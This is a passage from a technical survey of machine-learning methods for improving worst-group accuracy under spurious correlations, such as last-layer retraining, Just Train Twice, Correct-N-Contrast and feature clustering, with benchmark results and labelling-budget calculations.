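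LaBonte and colleagues also reported gains of up to 17 points from splitting the training set itself, running ERM on one part and class-balanced retraining on the other, which they called a free lunch because it requires no extra labels. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a weak starting point. Balancing classes by drawing the rarer class more often harms ERM when training runs long on CelebA and CivilComments, and retraining the last layer repairs the damage. Automatic feature reweighting, which gives more weight to held-out examples the first model predicts poorly, also improves the effective group balance without group labels.

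Equal group sizes are not always the best target either. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out group ratio approached 1.0. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which found that the best balance for MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups. As with group reweighting, equal sizes can put too much weight on a rare group that is easy to classify and too little on harder groups. Qiao and colleagues' method, GSR, therefore retrains the last layer with example weights based on influence scores, which estimate how each example affects the loss on other data. CROIS also avoids fixed weights, because it uses Group DRO, which adjusts them to the losses. That may be why it did so much better than subsampling on MultiNLI in the table above.

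### Spreading the labels to the training set

The other approach is to predict group labels for the training examples. This uses all the minority examples in the training set, such as CelebA's 1,387 blond men, and can change the features as well as the final layer. It requires at least one additional network and a full run of Group DRO.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a predictor of the spurious attribute on half of the labelled set and uses the other half to check it. The predictor also trains on unlabelled training examples, using its own prediction as the label whenever it is confident enough. To avoid labelling examples it has trained on, the predictor trains on two thirds of the training set and labels the remaining third. This is repeated until every example has a predicted attribute. Group DRO then trains a new network on the predicted groups, using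 the labelled set for model selection.

The predictor becomes confident about majority groups first. With 5% of CelebA's validation labels, it starts from four labelled blond men. Under a single confidence threshold, blond men made up 712 of the roughly 105,000 examples it learned from, or 0.68%, which is less than their real share. Nam and colleagues therefore keep a fixed threshold for the smallest group and raise the thresholds for the others until each group contributes about the same number of examples. This left between 501 and 716 examples per group and raised the predictor's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

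Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, use a simpler predictor, trained only on the labelled examples. It receives the class label as an input, which rules out the groups of every other class. Omitting the class label often lowered final worst-group accuracy by 10 points or more. With 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 for validation, BARACK reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on Waterbirds and 83.8% on CelebA. Group DRO with all the true group labels reached 90.9% and 89.3%.

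Errors in predicted group labels seem to do limited harm as long as they are close to random within each group. Sohoni and colleagues proved a bound in which the extra loss on the worst group, relative to the best possible model, grows with r/q, where r is the predictor's error rate and q is the share of the rarest group. For CelebA, q is 0.0085, so even a 1% error rate makes r/q larger than one and the bound uninformative. The bound has to allow for much worse cases than random errors, such as a predictor that mislabels exactly the examples that are hardest to classify. The actual predictor mislabelled about 14% of the examples in its worst group, yet the final classifier was still far better than ERM. When the researchers instead took the true group labels and flipped some at random to match the predictor's pattern of errors, group DRO usually did about as well as with the predicted labels.

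Another way to limit the damage is to keep the predictor's uncertainty. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let an example belong to several groups at once. Let Q_ig be the predicted probability that example i belongs to group g, and n_g the sum of these probabilities over all training examples. Their method, PG-DRO, minimizes the largest value over groups of

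(1/n_g) × Σ_i Q_ig × loss_i + C/√n_g.

If the predictor gives a landbird image a 70% probability of a water background and a 30% probability of a land background, the image counts 0.7 towards landbirds on water and 0.3 towards landbirds on land. When every probability is zero or one, this is ordinary Group DRO with the group-size adjustment. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, so part of the uncertainty comes from the images themselves.

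Ghosal and Li compared soft and hard labels from the same kind of predictor. With the whole validation set, soft labels raised worst-group accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0% on Waterbirds and from 88.6% to 90.0% on CelebA. With 5% of the labels, the gains were 1.7 and 1.9 points. Soft labels did better in all four comparisons, although the 1.9-point gain on CelebA amounts to classifying three or four more of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly.

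The next table shows worst-group accuracy when the researchers kept only part of the validation labels. BARACK is missing because its budgets are in labels per group. For comparison, the table includes Just Train Twice, which uses the labels only for selection.

| Data set and share of labels kept | Spread Spurious Attribute | PG-DRO | CROIS | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all | 89.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
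| Waterbirds, 20% | 88.9% | – | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Waterbirds, 10% | 88.9% | 90.3% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, all | 89.8% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, 20% | 88.9% | – | 89.6% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, 10% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, 5% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 87.3% | 82.2% |

Cutting the labels by 95% lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 points for the three validation-group methods. With the reduced set, they had about 60 labels on Waterbirds and 990 on CelebA, including seven to nine examples from the smallest group. Just Train Twice scored lower than all three at every budget, which supports Kirichenko and colleagues' advice to use any available group labels for fitting as well as tuning. The ranking of the other three methods is less informative, because the standard error on CelebA from the size of the test group alone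 is above two points, and Nguyen and colleagues tuned CROIS specially for the reduced budgets.

The Waterbirds rows also overstate how well small labelled sets work, since a random sample of 60 images with the training set's group proportions would contain, on average, less than one waterbird on land.

### Choosing a checkpoint after refitting

The methods so far refit or relabel around one ERM network. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead produces several candidate networks and chooses among them after refitting the last layer. It first trains briefly with ERM, then computes the average feature vector of each class, called a prototype. Each training example's margin is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to that of the other class. Examples whose background or other spurious attribute points to the wrong class tend to have low margins. ProME splits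 the training set at the median margin and treats the halves as two environments, meaning sets of data in which the spurious correlation differs in strength.

Training then continues with two penalties added to the average loss. One is the variance of the loss between the two halves. The other measures how much scaling the classifier's outputs would change each half's loss, and is small when the same classifier suits both halves. ProME saves checkpoints during training, freezes each one, and fits a group-balanced last layer on the labelled validation set, as in DFR. It keeps the pair of checkpoint and last layer with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

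The checkpoints are ranked only after refitting because selecting by worst-group accuracy earlier could discard a network with good features but a poor final layer.

ProME's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the best earlier method in the comparison that also fits on validation labels. About three quarters of the gain comes from CivilComments, where ProME scored 78.7% and GSR 71.7%. On Waterbirds the two differ by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues took GSR's scores from the GSR paper, so differences in experimental setup may account for some of the gap.

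Their ablations suggest that the gain comes more from having several checkpoints to choose from than from the inferred environments. Across four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy varied by 12.2 points before refitting and 1.25 points afterwards. Removing the penalties gave 90.7%, against 90.3% with them. On CelebA, refitting a single checkpoint gave 86.9%, while choosing among several gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on how the researchers picked the candidates. A practitioner could probably get much of this benefit by saving checkpoints during ordinary training and running DFR on each.

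ProME also provides evidence on whether the last layer should be refit on new data. With the features held fixed, refitting on group-balanced training data gave 73.8% on Waterbirds, while using validation data gave 92.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of minority examples, since the smallest group has 56 training images but 133 validation images. That cannot be the whole explanation, because validation data also did better on CelebA, by 1.8 points, even though the training set has over seven times as many blond men as the validation set. Memorization, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, would explain both results.

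### How many labels to collect

For all these methods, the number of labelled examples from the rarest group matters more than the total. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing examples of other groups from the labelled set made little difference to worst-group accuracy. If a group makes up a share p of the images, finding k examples of it requires labelling about k/p randomly chosen images. The counts Hill and colleagues list for CelebA's training set give the following labelling budget for 100 blond men.

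| Images to label | Number available | Blond men among them | Labels per blond man | Labels for 100 blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 162,770 | 1,387 | 117 | about 11,700 |
| Random blond images | 24,267 | 1,387 | 17.5 | about 1,750 |

The class labels already show who is blond, so the second approach needs no extra labelling to find the blond images. Labelling about 210 non-blond images as well would supply 100 men and 100 women, bringing the total to about 1,960 labels. These figures are averages, and the 1,750 could easily be 170 higher or lower by chance.

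The same approach would have worked on the validation set. All 182 of its blond men are among its 3,056 blond images, so labelling those images and about 370 non-blond ones would be enough to build a balanced DFR subset of the usual 728 images, with 17% of the labels. The ten subsets would overlap more than usual because they would draw from fewer non-blond images.

The number of labels per group can understate the labelling work. BARACK's 32 examples per group come to 128 training labels on CelebA, but someone labelling random images would have to label about 3,750 to find 32 blond men, or about 560 if they labelled only blond images. The validation set would require about as much labelling again.

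Nguyen and colleagues recommend filtering by class for severely imbalanced data such as CivilComments. When they retrained the last layer on 5% of its training set, worst-group accuracy was 63.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across runs, compared with 71.0% when they used half. Filtering reduces the number of group labels needed more when the class is smaller. Blond people are 15% of CelebA, so filtering for them cuts the number nearly sevenfold. If the rarest group belonged to a class that made up 80% of the data, filtering would cut the number by only a fifth.

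In that situation, it may help to look for examples on which two models disagree. In selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), LaBonte and colleagues compare an ERM network with a copy saved early in its training, and request class labels only for held-out examples on which their predictions differ. They then finetune the last layer on those examples. Minority-group examples are over-represented among the disagreements, so the selected set is better balanced across groups than the held-out data as a whole, even without group labels.

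SELF needed less than 3% of the held-out class labels, and in some cases as few as 20 labels. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.9%, 10.2 points above class-balanced retraining and 3.1 points below LaBonte and colleagues' version of DFR. On MultiNLI it nearly matched DFR, with 70.7% against 70.8%. On CivilComments with merged groups, it scored 79.1%, compared with 80.4% for class-balanced retraining. SELF still uses group labels to select hyperparameters, though LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of the usual number is enough.

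SELF reduces the number of class labels needed, whereas the CelebA budget above assumes that class labels already exist and only group labels have to be paid for. Someone collecting group labels could still use disagreements by first annotating the images on which the two models differ. This sample would over-represent minority examples that are hard for the models to classify, so it would be safer to add some randomly chosen images from each class, especially if the same labels will also be used to estimate worst-group accuracy.

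## Inferring groups from a first model's mistakes

Several group-inference methods use a first model's errors to infer which examples belong to minority groups. Most of them need selection-only labels, but the two 2026 methods described below use no group labels.

### Why early mistakes come from minority groups

These methods assume that a network learns the spurious attribute before the core feature. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) examined when this happens by swapping the roles of two attributes. In one data set of coloured handwritten digits, each digit appeared in its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on test images where digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. A network trained to recognise the colour scored 99.97%. The correlation reduced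 accuracy only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the label.

The training losses followed the same pattern. When colour was the spurious attribute, the loss on images that fitted the correlation soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on the other images rose at first and began to fall only later. For a while, then, a network's errors are mostly on minority examples. A large network eventually memorizes those examples too, and the methods differ mainly in how they deal with that.

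### The expected share of minority examples

Garg and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how many of the errors should come from minority groups. Suppose there are two classes and two values of the spurious attribute, which agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training data. The first model predicts whatever the attribute suggests, except in a share ε of cases. It is then wrong on a share ε of the majority examples, where following the attribute gives the right answer, and on a share 1 − ε of the minority examples, where following it gives the wrong one. Weighting these error rates by the size of the groups gives

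minority share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) + ερ].

If the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples and the model departs from the shortcut 2% of the time, minority examples make up 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.019), or about 72%, of the model's errors. They make up only 5% of the data, so they are about 14 times as common among the errors as in the full dataset.

The minority share of the errors drops to one half when ε is 5%, and to about a third when it is 10%. Minority examples outnumber majority examples among the errors only if ε is below 1 − ρ, meaning that the model's predictions break the rule less often than the labels do.

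### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) applies the idea directly:

1. Train a first model with ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect every training example it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on this set with ERM.

Stopping after T epochs keeps the first model from memorizing the minority examples. Liu and colleagues chose 60 epochs and an upweighting factor λ of 100 for Waterbirds, one epoch and a factor of 50 for CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 for each of the two text data sets.

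Liu and colleagues then used the true group labels to check what the error sets contained. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, ERM's worst group. But these made up only 19.1% of the set, which looks far below the 72% from Bayes' rule. The next table compares the two group by group. The counts in its last column are approximate because they are calculated from the reported rates.

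| Group | Training images | Errors expected from the formula | Errors of JTT's first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 70 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 180 | 68 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 55 | 49 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 21 | 136 |
| All | 4,795 | 326 | 257 |

The two figures differ mostly because the 72% covers both minority groups, while the 19.1% covers only waterbirds on land. The training set has just 56 such images, so even under the formula, they would make up only 17% of the errors. Adding the landbirds on water brings the measured minority share to 46%.

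Class imbalance accounts for much of the remaining gap. The formula assumes that the model departs from the shortcut equally often in both classes, but only 23% of the training images are waterbirds, and the first model seems to have over-predicted the more common class. It misclassified 13% of the waterbirds on water but only about 0.1% of the landbirds on land. It also correctly classified 63% of the landbirds on water, despite their background. As a result, more than half of the error set came from a majority group.

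When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used group labels to upweight only the true minority examples, it was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. Restricting the error set to minority examples therefore doesn't necessarily improve results, because the rarer class also needs extra weight.

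The counts in the table mean that, with 100 copies of each error, about 75% of the waterbirds and about 64% of the landbirds in the new training set are on water, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data. Together, the two effects remove most of the background's value for predicting the label, even though the groups are still far from equal in size.

On CivilComments, JTT's error set reflects class more than group. All eight groups of toxic comments that mention an identity appear in it at about 8.5 times their usual rate, and all eight non-toxic groups at less than a tenth of theirs. The first model must have labelled nearly everything non-toxic, so upweighting its errors is close to balancing the classes. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well as Group DRO on this data set.

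Liu and colleagues also tested whether JTT needs the particular images that the first model gets wrong. They replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86%. Replacing majority images with random images from either majority group lowered it much more, probably because most of the replacements were landbirds on land. On this evidence, JTT works as a crude form of group reweighting, in which the number of images from each group matters much more than which images they are.

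### Why choosing hard examples anew does worse

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also concentrates on high-loss examples, but without a separate first model. CVaR at level α is the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up a fraction α of the data can have a higher average loss, so minimizing CVaR should protect every group of that size without anyone having to identify it.

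CVaR training helped much less than JTT. Liu and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy at 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. They attribute the difference to CVaR training reselecting the high-loss examples at every step, while JTT finds its error set once and keeps it.

On Waterbirds, the percentage of the high-loss set made up of waterbirds on land fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and at times the set contained only about 20% of that group. This is probably because an example's loss falls once it gets more weight. The example then drops out of the set, others replace it, and the network can return to the shortcut. On CelebA, the best α was 0.00852, the share of blond men in the data, so the set held only about 1,390 images. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of this set than of JTT's error set, but it contained only 13% of them, compared with nearly 95% for JTT.

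Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by making JTT behave more like CVaR. They updated the error set during the second round of training, using the mistakes of the model being trained, and retuned the other settings each time.

| Epochs between updates of the error set | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |

Updating the error set frequently lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 15 points. Updating it every 50 epochs did slightly better than never updating it, so the error set can change during training as long as each version lasts long enough for the network to learn from it.

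### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues' own method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at the same time. The first is deliberately biased towards the shortcut. Where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is generalized cross-entropy,

(1 − p^q) / q,

with q between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network already finds easy have more influence. If q is 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%. The biased network thus goes on learning from the examples that fit the shortcut and largely neglects the rest.

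The second network learns with ordinary cross-entropy, but weights each example by

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss).

If a waterbird on land has a loss of 3 under the biased network and 1 under the second, its weight is 0.75. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.01 and 0.09 has a weight of 0.1.

The method depends on deliberately biasing the first network. On the coloured digits with a 99% correlation, accuracy on the balanced test set was 50.3% with ERM and 74.0% with the method. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%. That network had also partly learned the digits, so its losses no longer singled out the images with unusual colours.

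Learning from Failure does not require choosing a stopping time T for the first network, but it changes the example weights at every step. Liu and colleagues argue that such interleaved updates tend to destabilize training. They measured its worst-group accuracy at 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, both lower than JTT's.

### Correct-n-Contrast

Instead of changing how much each example counts, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use the first model to decide which examples the second should treat as similar. Their method, CnC, takes a random training example as an anchor and compares it with two kinds of others:

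- positives, which have the same class as the anchor but a different prediction from the first model
- negatives, which have a different class but the same prediction

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water that the first model classified correctly. A typical positive is a waterbird on land that it misclassified as a landbird, and a typical negative is a landbird on water that it misclassified as a waterbird. The second model learns features that place the two waterbirds close together and the landbird far from them, which it can't do by relying on the background.

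Let z be the anchor's feature vector, scaled to length one, and z⁺ that of a positive. The contrastive loss is the average over positives of

−log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z·z′/τ)],

where the sum runs over all the positives and negatives, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. CnC minimizes a weighted sum of this and the usual classification loss. Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound that supports the approach. Within a class, the gap between worst-group and average loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the features of different groups, plus a term that shrinks as the groups get larger.

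CnC's worst-group accuracy was 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Most of the gain over ERM comes from how CnC chooses pairs. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, as in standard supervised contrastive learning, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.3% and 61.5%.

They also tested how much JTT and CnC depend on an accurate first model. On coloured digits with a 99.5% correlation, they used the true colours instead of the first model's predictions, then replaced a growing share of those colours at random.

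| Share of predictions replaced | JTT | CnC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 25% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

CnC holds up better, but both lose a great deal. In the previous section, by contrast, random errors in predicted groups did little harm on other data sets. The strength of the correlation probably explains the difference. With only 0.5% of the examples in minority groups, replacing 1% of the predictions can add more majority examples to the error set than there are minority examples in the data.

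On real data, Zhang and colleagues report that the first model's output matched the spurious attribute for 94.7% of the images in Waterbirds and 84.0% in CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is weak evidence that the model had learned the background, because a network that had memorized every label would match the background 95% of the time. The CelebA figure is stronger evidence that the model had learned gender, because the label, hair colour, matches gender for only 55% of the training images.

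### Automatic feature reweighting

JTT and CnC both have to keep the first model from memorizing its training data, because memorization hides its mistakes. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* by looking for mistakes on data the model has not seen. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network to convergence on 80% of the training set and refits its last layer on the other 20%, without group labels.

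Let p_i be the probability that the first model gives to the correct class of held-out example i, and β_i one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The example's weight in the refitting loss is

μ_i = β_i exp(−γp_i) / Σ_j β_j exp(−γp_j).

The factor β_i balances the classes, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. When γ is zero, the weights depend only on class, so AFR reduces to class-balanced last-layer retraining, as Hill and colleagues point out. When γ is 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 gets about 63 times the weight of a same-class example with p = 0.99. AFR also penalizes the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one, which limits the damage to majority groups.

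On Waterbirds, setting AFR's γ to 4.4 gave the two minority groups 46% of the total weight. With tuned settings, worst-group accuracy was 90.4%. Worst-group accuracy stayed well above ERM's for every γ from 0 to 30, so the exact value does not seem critical on this dataset. On average, AFR took only 6% longer than ERM, while JTT took about three times as long and CnC more than six times as long.

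CelebA was harder, and AFR scored only 82.0%. Blond women are the second-worst group for the first model and outnumber blond men by about 16 to one, so any weighting that gives blond men enough influence tends to give blond women too much. Refitting the same last layer with truly group-balanced weights reached about 86%.

A better formula would probably not close this gap. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the weights that best balance the groups, given only the first model's predictions and the class labels, and it could not balance CelebA either. The same limit should apply to JTT, which weights examples using the same information. CnC may avoid this limit partly because Zhang and colleagues got their best results by clustering the first model's internal features, which can contain information about gender that its predictions lack.

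### Two methods from 2026

Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees keep the inferred groups as part of the final model. The network first trains for only one to three epochs, with one output per class. The method then splits each class into an easy node for the examples the network classified correctly and a hard node for those it got wrong. Each node gets its own output, and the network trains for up to 50 or 100 more epochs to predict the node instead of just the class. The nodes can be split again. For a new image, the highest-scoring node determines the predicted class and indicates which group the image probably belongs to.

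The method uses no group labels, even for tuning. Garg and colleagues chose the hyperparameters and number of splits that gave the highest validation accuracy on the worst of the tree's inferred groups. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

The nodes matched the true groups fairly well. The hard landbird node received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird node received 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard blond node received 73.3% of the blond men. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends heavily on an extra loss term that keeps the network accurate on the earlier, coarser split, and was 68.5% without it.

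The theoretical case for separate outputs is weaker than these results. In a Gaussian model similar to the one in the first section, Garg and colleagues show that the best single linear classifier has a worst-group error of 15.9%, while two specialists, one for majority and one for minority examples, have an error of 1.3% each. But this assumes that each image reaches the right specialist. With two classes and two backgrounds, the background and whether the image is a minority example together determine the label. The tree has to infer from the image whether it is a minority example, so the calculation greatly overstates what separate outputs can achieve.

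In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for minority examples after a network has memorized them. The idea is that predictions on memorized examples change more easily than predictions that follow a general rule. Kumar trained a ResNet-50 to convergence on Waterbirds, blurred every training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. This split each class in two, giving four inferred groups. Kumar then trained a new network, sampling equally from all four groups.

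| Group | Images flagged | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, inferred groups | Test accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, against 85.8% with true group labels. The blur flagged 70.4% of the minority images, but only 36.6% of the 462 flagged images were from minority groups. The results for landbirds on water suggest that these false alarms did some harm, although Kumar regards them as fairly harmless because they only give some majority images extra weight. By the rates in the table, about two thirds of the flagged landbirds were on land, so landbirds on water made up only about 18% of the landbirds in the new training sample,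 compared with 50% when the groups are known. Accuracy on this group rose by 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 points with true labels.

The flags may have an explanation other than fragile memorization. Blurring removes fine detail but preserves broad shapes and colours, so it may hide the bird while leaving the background recognisable. The model would then predict the class that usually appears with that background, which changes the prediction only for minority images. If so, the test would work less well where the core feature is as coarse as the spurious one. Drawing equally from the inferred groups also balances the classes, and Kumar did not measure how much of the gain came from that alone. The evidence is a single run on one data set with one blur strength.

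### How failure shows

An error set of the wrong size is the easiest failure to notice. If JTT's first model trains for too long, it fits every example, so the error set is empty and the second round is the same as ERM. If it trains too briefly, the error set approaches the whole training set, and the second round is close to ERM because upweighting every example changes nothing. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, but worst-group accuracy dropped as training moved towards 20 or 100 epochs. AFR avoids this problem because it uses held-out examples and gives each one some weight.

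Mislabelled examples are harder to spot. Nam and colleagues point out that networks also learn them late, so an early-stopped model misclassifies them along with the minority examples. By the Bayes calculation, if 5% of the labels are wrong at random and the correlation is 95%, the error set contains as many mislabelled majority examples as correctly labelled minority ones, about 42% each. JTT would then copy the mislabelled examples up to 100 times. AFR would also give them high weights, and blurring might well flag them, since a network has to memorize them too. Hill and colleagues note that the standard Waterbirds data contain some incorrect labels. Looking through a sample of the error set is a quick check, and on Waterbirds someone could go through all 257 images.

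The first model's mistakes can also be a weak signal when the minority examples are easy to learn. Garg and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and only 234 of the 43,542 training images were eights. Worst-group accuracy was already 80.8% after the brief first stage, so the first model's mistakes were a poor guide to which images were eights. ERM alone reached 93.9%, while neural classification trees scored 93.7%, CnC 92.8% and JTT 92.2%. The weak signal did little harm here because ERM left little to correct. The problem is more serious when the network learns the spurious attribute slowly, since the first model's mistakes may then miss the minority groups even though the final network relies on that attribute.

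## Inferring groups from clusters, invariance tests and comparison data

Researchers have inferred hidden groups from a first model's mistakes, but also from the clusters that a network's features form, splits of the data that break an invariance condition, and correlations that differ between two data sets. A more elaborate version of error-based inference uses two networks that evaluate each other's training examples.

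### Clusters of features

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, looks for groups within each class:

1. Train a network with ERM and compute the features of every training example.
2. Reduce the features to a few dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster each class separately, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated they are.
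4. Split the clusters further to find small ones, and discard splits that look arbitrary.
5. Train a new network with Group DRO, treating each cluster as a group.

The extra splitting is there because standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups that matter most.

If a classifier is more accurate on one group than on another in the same class, the two groups must be at least partly separable in its features. Its predictions depend only on those features, so identical feature distributions would give equal accuracy. Separable groups don't necessarily form clusters, however, and Sohoni and colleagues assume in their theory that each group's features follow a distinct Gaussian distribution. Under that assumption, the extra loss on the worst group shrinks at about the same rate as with true group labels, roughly one over the square root of the number of examples.

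The next table shows how well the best-matching cluster recovered each minority group. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that is in the cluster. Every run reached at least these values.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
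| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, using BiT features | 6% | 93% | 68% |

At these rates, the CelebA cluster with most of the blond men contains about 8,700 images, 86% of them women. If Group DRO gives this cluster more weight, most of that weight goes to women. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for Group DRO with true groups. On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%.

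The last row comes from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large data set. Its blond-men cluster had only about 1,000 images, nearly all of which did show blond men, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But BiT features did worse than ERM features on the other three data sets, and Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two kinds of features.

Clusters can reveal a weakness that a model's average performance hides, even when retraining on them doesn't fix it. On a data set of skin lesions, 70% of runs found a cluster of benign images in which at least 77% had required a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the other clusters. ERM's AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy cases. Retraining with GEORGE raised the lower figure only to 0.876.

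### Clusters of heatmaps

ExMap clusters heatmaps instead of features. It computes the heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a score. Chakraborty and colleagues cluster the heatmaps of all validation images together, then divide each cluster by class. They assume that different pixels drive the predictions in different groups.

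They used the resulting groups in DFR, and did the same with GEORGE's clusters. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Groups | Second stage | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Group DRO | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| GEORGE | DFR | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| ExMap | DFR | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| True groups | DFR | 92.1% | 86.9% |

Replacing Group DRO with DFR gained 15.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.6 on CelebA, while replacing features with heatmaps gained about one point on each. The Waterbirds scores are also poor evidence that the clusters match the groups, because LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining did just as well without any groups. On CelebA, that retraining scored about ten points lower, so the clusters probably help there.

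Heatmaps had a clearer advantage with two spurious attributes. In UrbanCars, a data set of urban and country cars, both the background and a second object in the scene usually match the type of car. When neither matched, ERM's accuracy was 69.0 points below its average. The drop was 63.4 points with GEORGE's clusters, 30.7 with ExMap's and 14.2 with true groups. Heatmaps may help here because the background and the object occupy different pixels, whereas a network's features can mix them.

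### Distance from the class average

NSF, the method in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler rule. It computes the average feature vector of each class and puts an example in the minority group if it is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. These examples are the ones a nearest-average classifier would get wrong, so the signal is close to the error-based one.

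The rule requires a strong spurious feature. In Li and colleagues' model, the label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1, and they agree with probability ρ. An example's features are Ba, y and some noise, so B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. The average for class y is then (2ρ − 1)By in the spurious direction and y in the core direction. An example whose spurious attribute disagrees with its label is closer to the wrong average exactly when

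(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

B has to be above 1.05 with 95% agreement and above 1.41 with 75% agreement. If the spurious feature is weaker than this, the rule finds no minority examples.

NSF then estimates what the class average would be without the spurious correlation by taking the midpoint between the averages of the two inferred groups. It learns to rescale each feature so that examples move towards these midpoints, which shrinks the features related to the spurious attribute. It then refits the classifier on equal numbers of examples from the inferred majority and minority groups. These steps take seconds once the ERM network is trained, and they use validation data without group labels.

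Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure is nearly 10 points above the one Li and colleagues list for Group DRO with true groups. The comparison may not be fair, because scores on the four merged CivilComments groups tend to be about 10 points higher than scores on the 16 overlapping ones. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray data set, NSF scored 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for Group DRO.

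### Searching for the split that breaks invariance

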